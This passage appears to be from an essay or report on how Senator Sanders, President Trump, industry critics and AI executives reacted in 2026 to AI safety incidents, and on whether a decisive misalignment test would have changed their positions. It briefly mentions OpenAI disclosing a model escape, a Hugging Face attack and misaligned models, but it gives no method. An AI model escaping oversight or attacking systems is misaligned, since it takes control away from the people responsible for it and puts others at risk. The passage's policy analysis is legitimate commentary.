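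Anthropic also has a strong interest in believing that it will succeed. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to maintain that careful work can make the risks acceptable, because otherwise he could not justify racing to build superintelligence. Anthropic may be right about the risks, but people whose strategy depends on a belief tend to demand a lot of evidence before giving it up, and they might explain each failed test as a fault in that one model.

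### Politicians and critics

In an August 2026 letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg pause AI development. He cited the Hugging Face attack, the first use of AI to create new viruses, and the companies' own promises. OpenAI had said in 2025 that if its models reached a critical level of ability, it would halt development until strong safeguards were in place. Meta had promised to stop if it could not reduce a critical risk. Both companies could reply that their safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause six months before the letter. Sanders would have had a much stronger case if the companies had promised to stop whenever a model failed a particular test, and a model had failed it.

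President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI by 14 September (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). He did not soften his language over the next two weeks, when OpenAI disclosed another escape and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026; Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

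Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord the same day as his vow, so the incidents may have made him more willing to accept non-binding safety measures. His remarks don't make clear whether he doubts the danger or accepts it for the sake of rapid progress. Proof that a model was misaligned might change his mind only if he doubts the danger.

Other critics objected to the companies' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, said that the regulation Amodei wants would let established companies write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker. Le Pogam has an interest in the matter, since rules that favour large companies could hurt his. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic had presented its training delay to investors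 as a business risk and later to the public as leadership on safety.

Critics questioned Anthropic's motives in June, before the public knew about the Hugging Face incident, so the later complaints were probably not a response to the new evidence. A perfect test would not settle those complaints either, because it could prove that a model was misaligned but not that a law was fair or that a regulator would use its powers honestly.

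Proof would not remove the fear of rivals either. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that there was no chance of a slowdown, because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it. By September, according to Axios, executives and researchers at the leading AI companies increasingly saw a race that they could not safely slow on their own, and they wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. They already took the danger seriously, so a test would help them mainly by convincing their rivals.

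All of these people were reacting to warnings. Those who did little may have doubted that the models were misaligned. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, someone could reasonably blame the test's security or the way OpenAI had set the task. But Le Pogam's distrust of regulators and the executives' fear of their competitors did not depend on such doubt. The November dispute between employees depended partly on an uncertainty that a perfect test could resolve. Those who believed they could repair the models could have tried, and the test would have shown both sides whether the repair had worked.
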